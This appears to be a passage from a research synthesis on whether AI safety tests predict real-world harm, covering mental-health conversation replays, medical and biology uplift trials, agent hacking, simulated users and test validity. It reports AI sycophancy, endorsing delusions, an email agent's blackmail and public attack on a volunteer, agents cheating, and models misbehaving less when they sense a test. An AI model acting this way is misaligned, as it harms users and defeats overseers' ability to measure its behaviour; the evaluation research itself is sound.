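OpenAI later tested conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe replies about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", temporary notes that carry relevant warnings from one chat to the next. In tests across several chats, safe replies on the same subjects improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant.

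These tests come much closer to the conversations described in the lawsuits. But a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure from production. It did compare long simulated conversations with live results for the August update to GPT-5.6, and only the simulation showed a rise in unsafe replies about self-harm.

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested models on real conversations that went badly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the same collection of harmed users' logs, each up to about 20 messages long. As in OpenAI's simulations, the model under test writes the next reply, in this case after every user message, and a second model grades it for 16 kinds of behaviour.

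Longer histories made the results worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Because the model might have been copying the original chatbot's bad replies in the added text, the researchers adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared in those replies. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. This supports OpenAI's statement that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, and it means that short test conversations will miss part of the problem.

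Moore and colleagues also ran GPT-4o through these conversations, most of which had originally involved GPT-4o. It behaved much better the second time:

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o in the replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusion-related, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship-related, such as expressing romantic interest | 67.0% | 36.0% |
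| Helping or encouraging harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The replays showed only a little over half of the bad behaviour that users experienced, but this gap may come from how the researchers chose the stretches of conversation. They picked them because the original replies were bad, and a model's replies vary by chance, so a rerun would look better even if it recreated the original conditions perfectly. Alternatively, the replay may have left out something that made the original replies worse, such as ChatGPT's memory, its standing instructions or the exact version of the model. In that case, the test understates the danger. The researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying stretches chosen at random from the same logs, because selection would then no longer favour the rerun.

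Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusion-related behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's newer Gemini models did not consistently improve on its earlier ones. GPT-5.4, however, improved sharply on OpenAI's earlier models. It showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies and discouraged harm in 63.2% of the cases that called for it, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations. These percentages come from only 18 people's conversations, so they are a poor guide to how often the wider public encounters such replies.

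The replay also cannot show how users would have responded to the new replies, and more transcripts would not change that. After each new reply, it returns to the original conversation, so the user's next message still answers what the old chatbot wrote. If a better model had questioned a delusion at the tenth message, the person might have calmed down, become angry, or left for another chatbot. Moore and colleagues did not test models in conversation with real people, because they could not find a good way to design such an experiment.

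## Medical advice and laboratory biology: testing the model alone and testing people who use it

When the subject is less dangerous than a mental health crisis, researchers can give a model to hundreds of volunteers and measure what they do with its answers. These trials measure what happens after the model replies, a part of the expected-harm formula that most red-team tests leave out. In medical advice and laboratory biology, models have done much better alone than their users did with them. This gap is bad news in medicine, where people hope to benefit from the model's information, but reassuring in biology, where the worry is that a malicious beginner will benefit from it.

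### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run from August to October 2024. Each participant read a description of a health problem and imagined having it at home. They had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

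Some participants got help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later to simulated patients who consulted the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
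| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with chatbots, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly. Someone who had tested only the models would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

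The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would score higher even if each guess was no more likely to be right. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, and there the gap was about 12 percentage points instead of 60, and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

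### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their answers. So at most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition then named one.

Many users left out information that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

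Even when the right condition came up, participants had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. A grader who checks only whether a reply contains the right condition would miss this problem.

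The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. People who are actually ill can notice things that a written scenario leaves out and have more reason to keep asking questions, but they may also be frightened. The models tested are also old, and a newer one might do more to draw out symptoms that patients don't think to mention, as doctors do. Only another trial with people would show whether that helps them decide.

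### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. But their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%.

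In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario and instructions to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It consulted one of the three models before answering the same questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models did alone. Real people's results on that decision did differ from the models' own.

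The simulated patients also varied too little. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of them, all ten simulated patients were right about the level of care or all ten were wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of real patients mention the decisive symptom, and that a model gives good advice 90% of the time when told about the symptom and 30% of the time otherwise. Real patients will then get good advice 60% of the time, but a simulated patient who always mentions the symptom will get it 90% of the time, and one who never does, 30%.

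Simulated patients did not reliably show which scenarios confuse people most. If they matched real people perfectly, a graph of human scores against simulated scores would have a slope of 1. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were zero or slightly negative, so the simulation gave no useful information about where people would struggle.

### Beginners in a laboratory

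In biology, the results of testing models alone look alarming. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such questions test whether a model knows what an expert knows, but they don't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

The largest trial of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent a kind of virology work that could be misused. They were randomly split into 77 who had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 who had the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which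 block dangerous requests, were off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three of the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted the result beforehand.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
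| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed, by a factor of five in the group with AI and by a factor of nearly two in the group without it.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with success rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

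Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

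The trial also left out parts of the real problem, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Even the low completion rate therefore probably overstates what the same beginners could do alone.

### The same models on written questions

AI helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 beginners worked on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, beginners with AI also beat experts who had worked without it.

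Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference can't be due to one study using newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The laboratory participants' ratings fit this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to handle equipment better than text can.

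However, the participants' experience also differed. Some of those in the study by Zhang and colleagues had tested language models before, while those in the laboratory had four hours of training. Even on written problems, the models often scored higher alone than the beginners who were using them, so people were not making full use of what the models could do. Bean and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, but there the models helped people no more than an ordinary search did, whereas they helped a great deal on written biology problems.

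### Wrong advice in the laboratory

A common explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. If this were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenged that explanation by reanalyzing the participants' conversations and notebooks.

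One task starts with a choice of materials, which a person can work out entirely on a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the right materials but the wrong method.

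The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, part of the failure seems to have come from errors that a better model could avoid, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The newer models also handled badly written prompts better.

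This evidence is about the advice, not what beginners would do with it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with 2026 models. The review cites a finding that current leading models can accurately guide a user through one hazardous procedure, but that does not show how many beginners would succeed. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's newest test in this area, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Raw data are closer to what a scientist sees than the tidy figures in published papers, but this test does not involve beginners either.

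Some findings point towards greater uplift than Hong and colleagues measured. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. Its internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. The first result concerns written plans, for which Zhang and colleagues also found a large effect. The second is compatible with the trial, in which four people with AI completed the core tasks, but measuring uplift also requires knowing how many would have succeeded without AI.

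### How long the gap will last

Better advice and more practice are both reasons to expect the gap between models and their users to shrink. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment could have helped the model find the fault. According to METR's account, by one of the trial's authors, trials may understate what a model makes possible because people take time to learn to use it, and because others may spend months building tools around it. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at the one task where enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. More hours with a chatbot may therefore not be enough unless people also find better ways to use it.

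Agents could much more quickly shrink the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with it, because agents depend less on the user. The best evidence comes from hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. AI chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

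The person in the second test did little more than start the agent and restart it when it got stuck. Both the model and the way of using it had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. RAND's researchers also ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting beginners. Even so, a forecast for 2026 based on the chatbot result would have been badly wrong within months.

Laboratory work should change more slowly, because a person still has to do the physical tasks unless an automated laboratory can. An agent could remove the planning errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found but leave the practical ones. Trials also take so long that their results are soon out of date. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding. The laboratory trial cost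 $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks.

Even a trial that reliably measured uplift would not measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That estimate is a judgement, and there is no record of past attacks to check it against. It makes sense that the risk would rise by less than the uplift, because some people who could cause an outbreak need no help from AI, and most beginners have no wish to cause one.

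### When a simulated user can replace a person

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to run for every new version of a model, so developers increasingly use a second language model to play the user. The simulated patients in the medical study were a poor substitute for real people, and researchers have found similar problems with simulated users in customer service, where an agent helps with tasks such as returning a purchase.

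*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles, and rarely showed frustration or left anything unclear. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favourably than people did. A developer who used them both to hold the conversations and to judge them would overestimate the agents at both steps.

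*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users had overestimated how well the agents would do on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so testers can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Real people sometimes get more out of a system than a simulation predicts, just as GAO's investigators got information from chatbots that had refused their prewritten prompts. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a product that looked fine in testing could work much worse for them.

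A simulated user can stand in for a person only if it makes similar mistakes, leaves out similar information and gives up at a similar point. Testers can't establish this by checking that its messages sound natural. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) offers a better approach: sort conversations by what the user does, then compare how common each kind of behaviour is among real and simulated users. For medical advice, a tester could compare how often real and simulated users leave out an important symptom at first, mention it when asked, and follow the advice. These rates would probably differ for people in distress.

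Persistence matters most for deliberate misuse. Suppose each attempt to get round a safeguard has an independent 2% chance of working. Somebody who stops after three attempts will succeed about 6% of the time, and somebody who makes 100 attempts will succeed about 87% of the time. A simulated attacker could produce either figure, depending on how many attempts its designers allow. Developers could set a realistic limit by counting how often users of banned accounts tried again after a refusal, although those records would leave out attackers who were never caught.

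## How realistic a test must be

Artificial tests have predicted some things about deployment well and others badly. For the main cases, the table shows which kinds of claim also held in deployment: possibility, direction or ranking, rate, harm, or absence (that a failure won't happen).

| What people tested | What happened in the field or with real people | What carried over | Likeliest reason |
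| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects in psychology laboratories | 14% had the opposite sign | Direction, mainly for large effects | A change of setting easily reverses a small effect |
| Card dealers in a laboratory market | Higher offers still bought better cards, but quality was about a grade lower | Direction, not rate | Dealers knew they were in an experiment |
| OpenAI's Challenging Prompts | They predicted the direction of 7 of 13 large changes | Nothing reliably | OpenAI chose prompts on which older models had failed |
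| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | They predicted 12 of 13 large changes, with a median error of 1.5-fold and a worst error of 21-fold | Direction and a rough rate | The messages were real, but the technical set-up differed |
| Blunt requests in jailbreak benchmarks | Recorded scams and propaganda mostly used ordinary requests, such as translation | Not harm | The harm came from the user's purpose |
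| Prewritten attack prompts on four chatbots | Investigators who adapted their messages got usable information from all four | Not absence | Fixed prompts don't change after a refusal |
| AI attacks on simulated company networks | A wave of AI-assisted attacks on weakly defended organisations followed | Possibility | Real networks had similar weaknesses |
| Blackmail by an email agent | One agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Possibility, not rate | Researchers had removed the harmless options |
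| Checks on the April 2025 GPT-4o update | Flattery was obvious within days | Not absence | No release test measured flattery |
| Difficult conversations about psychosis and mania | Failures fell by 65% in production, against 89% on the test | Direction, not size | Known failures are easier to fix |
| Models answering medical scenarios alone | Models named a relevant condition 95% of the time, and people using them under 35% | Not benefit to users | People left out symptoms and misjudged the answers |
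| Models answering virology questions | Beginners with AI completed laboratory tasks about as rarely as those without it | Not harm | Some advice was wrong, and beginners lacked practice |

Some of these comparisons involve volunteers or government investigators and are closer to deployment than a list of prompts, but they are not records of ordinary use.

### What the successful predictions share

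The tests that made correct predictions contained whatever caused the behaviour outside the test. Buyers who offered more gave dealers a reason to supply better cards in both markets. The replayed conversations contained the ordinary requests that led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator.

Each misleading test left out something that mattered in deployment. The prewritten attack prompts didn't include an attacker who would try again after failing, and the medical tests didn't include patients who forget to mention a symptom. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had real users try the model but didn't measure flattery.

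The successful tests had little else in common. Replays use real messages word for word, while AISI's networks had no defenders or real users. The network tests showed only that certain attacks had become possible, but the replays gave approximate rates. Overall resemblance to real life is therefore a poor guide to whether a test will predict anything. Testers do better to ask what produces the behaviour and whether the test includes it.

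A dozen cases provide limited support for general rules. Such comparisons exist only where someone had both a test and a record of deployment, and nearly all the evidence about rates comes from one company, which chose what to publish.

### What each claim requires

The criteria below are drawn from these cases, and no regulator or developer has adopted them as a standard. Their numbers are judgements, and others could reasonably set them a little higher or lower.

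To show that a failure is possible, a tester must produce it in a situation that could arise, and others must be able to reproduce it. A person should rerun the same inputs and read the result, because automated graders make mistakes. The failure can be rare, since even two failures in 1,000 attempts show that it is possible. The situation can be improbable, as long as a user, attacker or accident could bring it about. One verified case may be enough to act on. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. Such a case can justify a fix or restricted access before anybody knows how often it happens.

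To show whether failures are becoming more or less common, or to rank models, a test must produce failure rates well away from 0% and 100%, so that the score can move either way. Every model had a 0% failure rate on OpenAI's extremism prompts, while the rate in deployment rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although it remained tiny. Failure rates between roughly 5% and 95% avoid this problem, and changes in them take fewer prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The same formula gives about 155 prompts per model for a drop from 20% to 10%.

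Choosing harder prompts to raise the failure rate can make the ranking less relevant to deployment, as the results for violent wrongdoing suggest. A test therefore also needs a record of correctly predicting changes in deployment. Getting nine out of ten large changes right would be a reasonable minimum, because guessing does that well only about 1% of the time. Replayed conversations meet this standard, but Challenging Prompts do not. A new test's ranking applies only to its own prompts until somebody checks it against deployment.

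Estimating a rate requires representative inputs, the tools and safeguards of the deployed product, and the same grader before and after release. Williams and colleagues also fixed in advance which two weeks of real use they would count, starting seven days after GPT-5.4's release, so they couldn't later choose a period with more favorable results. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that applying the same procedure twice does not make both measurements valid, so even with the same grader, people should check a sample of replies from both models, including replies that the grader passed.

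Claims about harm require a study of people using the model, or records of what happened to them. Combining separate studies often fails to support such a claim, as Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Even if two studies are sound, the second may depend on something the first did not establish. For example, companies advertised their legal research tools as free of invented answers, citing the tools' design, but a later evaluation found invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

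Reynolds recommends comparing the two studies on system, population, conditions, outcome and period. In the biology evidence, the conditions and outcome differ, so AI's large benefit to beginners on written problems does not imply a similar benefit in the laboratory.

The claim that a failure is absent is the hardest to support. It requires enough independent trials that the failure would probably appear if it existed, and testers as able and persistent as the attackers the claim covers. Kaur proposes checking the testers by having them attack a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often they succeed. She says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this figure.

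A claim of absence should also give the rate below which it no longer applies. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. They sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of that size, a behaviour at the limit would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. The audit found nothing new. The claim is well defined, but it depends on the audit detecting every behaviour that appears ten or more times, and the only evidence that it could was one earlier discovery, calculator hacking.

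### Checks on six parts of a test

These claims depend on different parts of a test. The checks and pass marks below belong to the same synthesis.

| Part of the test | Check | Pass mark | When to ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Sort test prompts and relevant real requests by kind, and compare the shares | The test covers every kind that makes up at least 1% of the real requests, and the tester weights the results by real shares | The claim is only that a failure is possible |
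| Person | Compare how often simulated and real users omit key facts, retry after a refusal and follow advice | Each simulated rate is within 5 percentage points of the real one | The reply does the damage by itself, for example by leaking private data |
| Length | Measure the failure rate at several conversation lengths | The tests reach a length that only 5% of relevant real conversations exceed | The failure rate stays level as conversations get longer |
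| Tools | Replay the current model's own tasks in the test environment | The failure rate is within a factor of 1.5 of the real one | The behaviour does not depend on tools |
| Recognisability | Add or remove signs of a test and measure the failure rate again | The rate changes by less than the difference the tester needs to detect | Earlier experiments found that such signs do not affect this behaviour |
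| Outcome | Inspect what changed in the product, or what people did | Inspection confirms at least 95% of sampled verdicts, counting failures and passes separately | The claim is only about the content of replies |

The factor of 1.5 for tools comes from the median error of OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 models. Its later replays of GPT-5.5 were more accurate. Some of the other limits are more arbitrary, including the 1% limit. A kind of request that makes up 0.5% of the total could still cause most of the harm, so a tester should lower that limit for dangerous subjects.

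Even realistic prompts are no substitute for real users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous replies. Access to tools can matter as much as real users. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports violations in its stress tests of agents but none when models worked as ordinary chatbots. The paper says its violation rates are higher than those in routine use, where ambiguity, pressure to finish the job and the power to act seldom occur together.

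Testers have to look beyond the transcript to verify an outcome. Palia and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it has issued a refund. The agent may not have asked the payment tool to act, and even a recorded request doesn't prove that money moved, so the tester has to check the account. To judge whether the customer was entitled to the refund, the tester also needs to know the company's policy and the customer's identity.

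### Measuring whether a test looks like a test

Researchers often measure how recognisable tests are with a "realism win rate", which is how often a judge mistakes a test transcript for the real one, as in OpenAI's discriminator test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports the rate with and without the technical material around the conversation, which helps to show whether the conversation or that material is unconvincing.

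Realism ratings depend on the order in which transcripts are shown and on the choice of real transcripts. *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges rated test transcripts as more realistic when they came second, so testers should show each pair in both orders. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, giving an AI auditor more lifelike user messages did not make the full transcripts harder for judges to identify as tests. The evidence suggested that judges could still recognize them by their harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

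Even a well-staged scenario about misconduct will look odd beside an ordinary chat. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by continuing real sessions. Its comparison set of 30 real sessions includes ten with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a session as a test. It also compares each continuation's win rate with the original session's to see whether the continuation made the material less convincing.

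A more convincing test does not always produce a different result. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Judges then mistook its tests for cheating for real use 32.8% of the time on average, up from 4.6%, but models did not cheat significantly more or less often. This is some reason to worry less about whether tests for ordinary cheating are recognisable. But judges still identified the improved tests about two-thirds of the time, so a fully convincing test might produce a different result.

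It is better to measure whether signs of a test change the model's behaviour than whether a judge can spot them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that measured this effect on behaviour. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and introducing thoughts about being tested reduced it. Counting how often a model mentions a test is easier, but *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that the count gives only a lower bound on awareness.

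### How existing schemes compare

Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long held that the evidence a test needs depends on the claim somebody wants to make with it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this idea to AI through five forms of validity:

- Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity is whether scores agree with, or predict, an accepted standard.
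- Construct validity is whether the test measures the trait it is supposed to measure.
- External validity is whether the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test, such as developers training models to pass it.

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about something directly measurable or about an abstract trait. A high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. In safety testing, the share of replies that give unsafe advice is measurable, while "trustworthiness" is abstract. When the claim is about something measurable other than what the test measures, they put criterion validity first. Past agreement between test results and results in deployment is evidence of criterion validity.

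Their framework is broader than the criteria proposed here, but it sets no numerical pass marks. It also has no separate category for the harm a model causes, since consequential validity covers the effects of the test. Uuk and colleagues applied the framework more strictly, using three of its forms of validity to assess research on loss of control. They called a study's evidence speculative if they rated it insufficient on any one of the three. The same rule makes sense for red-teaming, because realistic prompts cannot make up for leaving the user out of a test when the harm depends on what the user does.

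Kaur's reporting template is more precise about statistics. It has 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm. They include what counts as one trial, the exact number of trials and failures, how many replies the tester sampled per prompt, how similar the prompts are, and which claim the result supports. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers for both failures and trials.

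The template also asks how strong the evidence has to be. Kaur derives this from two judgements:

required shift in the odds = (cost of releasing an unsafe model ÷ cost of an unnecessary delay) × (prior odds that the model is unsafe)

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test, the test has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100 to justify release. This makes the developer state openly how much risk it will tolerate. But the template has only one field for how well the prompts match deployment, and none for tools, users or damage, so a developer could fill it in perfectly for a test that predicts little about real use.

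*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) offers a rubric for judging a staged scenario. The study tested how agents cope with unexpected changes, such as a folder that no longer accepts files, and scored each change from 1 to 5 for plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is whether the event could happen in practice, from "implausible" to a documented failure. Fidelity is how well the staging reproduces the event, from an incoherent imitation to a near-exact copy. Across 345 pairs of tasks, the average scores were 3.77 for plausibility and 4.44 for fidelity.

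Keeping the scores separate is useful because low scores on each need different fixes. Better software can improve a crude imitation of a common event, but it cannot make a far-fetched event more likely. An inbox that reveals an affair and a shutdown on the same afternoon would probably score 2 for plausibility ("technically possible but contrived") no matter how realistic its emails were. The scores should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.5 judged each change only once and had helped create the changes. A plausibility score of 5 means only that something has happened before, so it can support a claim that the event is possible but not an estimate of how often it happens.

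Palia and colleagues come closest to judging each claim separately. Their proposed record links one version of a product, one claim and one decision. Reviewers say whether the evidence supports, partly supports, does not support or contradicts the claim, or leaves it unsettled. The record also names the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty. This would have helped with the GPT-4o update, because somebody would have had to write down which evidence showed that the model did not flatter people. Palia and colleagues admit that such records can become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for completing them.

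### What realism costs

Banaji and Crowder objected to everyday memory research because realistic settings are hard to control, and the same objection applies here. If an agent misbehaves in a messy copy of a real office, the tester may not know why. But testers can often add realism while changing one thing at a time. Singh and colleagues took tasks that an agent had already solved in fairly realistic environments and changed one condition on which the solution depended. They kept the instructions and grading the same, so the comparison isolated the effect of the change. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%.

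Privacy is a harder problem, because the most realistic test material is other people's conversations. Palia and colleagues list ways to reduce the intrusion, including studies with consent, records stripped of identifying details, secure environments for analysis, and synthetic conversations. They warn that each can remove details that made the material realistic. For example, a message may be alarming because of somebody's age, job and family, which a privacy filter might delete. Developers can limit the intrusion by using private data only for claims that require it. Showing that a harm is possible requires no private data, and testers can make a first comparison between models with invented prompts.

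Realistic sampling also misses rare disasters, which is a good reason to keep contrived tests, even though their failure rates do not predict how often failures will occur in deployment. When a failure may be too rare for any practical test to rule out, Kaur recommends that the developer say so and name the other evidence it relies on. For a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon, this could include trials with beginners and evidence that account monitoring works.

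### An example: 400 prompts about self-harm

Suppose a developer writes 400 prompts in which somebody talks about harming themselves, and sends each one once to a new model. An automated grader marks 12 replies as unsafe. The failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2% if the prompts are independent.

The result nearly establishes that the model can give unsafe replies, but it needs confirmation, because a grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 100 would produce about four false alarms in a test of this size. At least two clinicians should read each of the 12 replies, with a third to settle disagreements, since the clinicians who assessed replies for OpenAI did not always agree. The developer should also rerun each prompt ten times, which takes only 120 more replies. If one confirmed failure recurs, and a person might plausibly write the prompt, the developer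 has shown that the failure is possible and has enough reason to fix it.

The result does not yet show whether the new model is better or worse than the old one. The easiest way to find out is to send the old model the same 400 prompts. Suppose both models fail on six prompts, only the new model fails on another six, and only the old model fails on 24. If the models were equally safe on these prompts, a split at least as uneven as 24 to six would occur about once in 700 tests, so the new model is almost certainly safer on prompts like these.

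Extending that ranking to deployment requires a record of how test results have compared with real failure rates. The developer could start one by running the 400 prompts on several older models whose real failure rates it already knows, which would take a few thousand replies. This step matters because test failures can rise without a similar change in deployment. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts about self-harm rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the real rate barely changed. A handful of older models cannot provide ten large changes, so the record would give only modest support at first.

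The 3% is the failure rate on invented prompts, so it does not estimate how often real users will get an unsafe reply. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the model failed on 3% of those messages and on no others, 1.5 in every 100,000 messages would get an unsafe reply. But real messages may be easier or harder than the invented prompts, and failures may also occur in messages without such signs. Across four GPT-5 models, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about self-harm was between about 350 and 1,300 times the real rate, so no single multiplier could convert one into the other.

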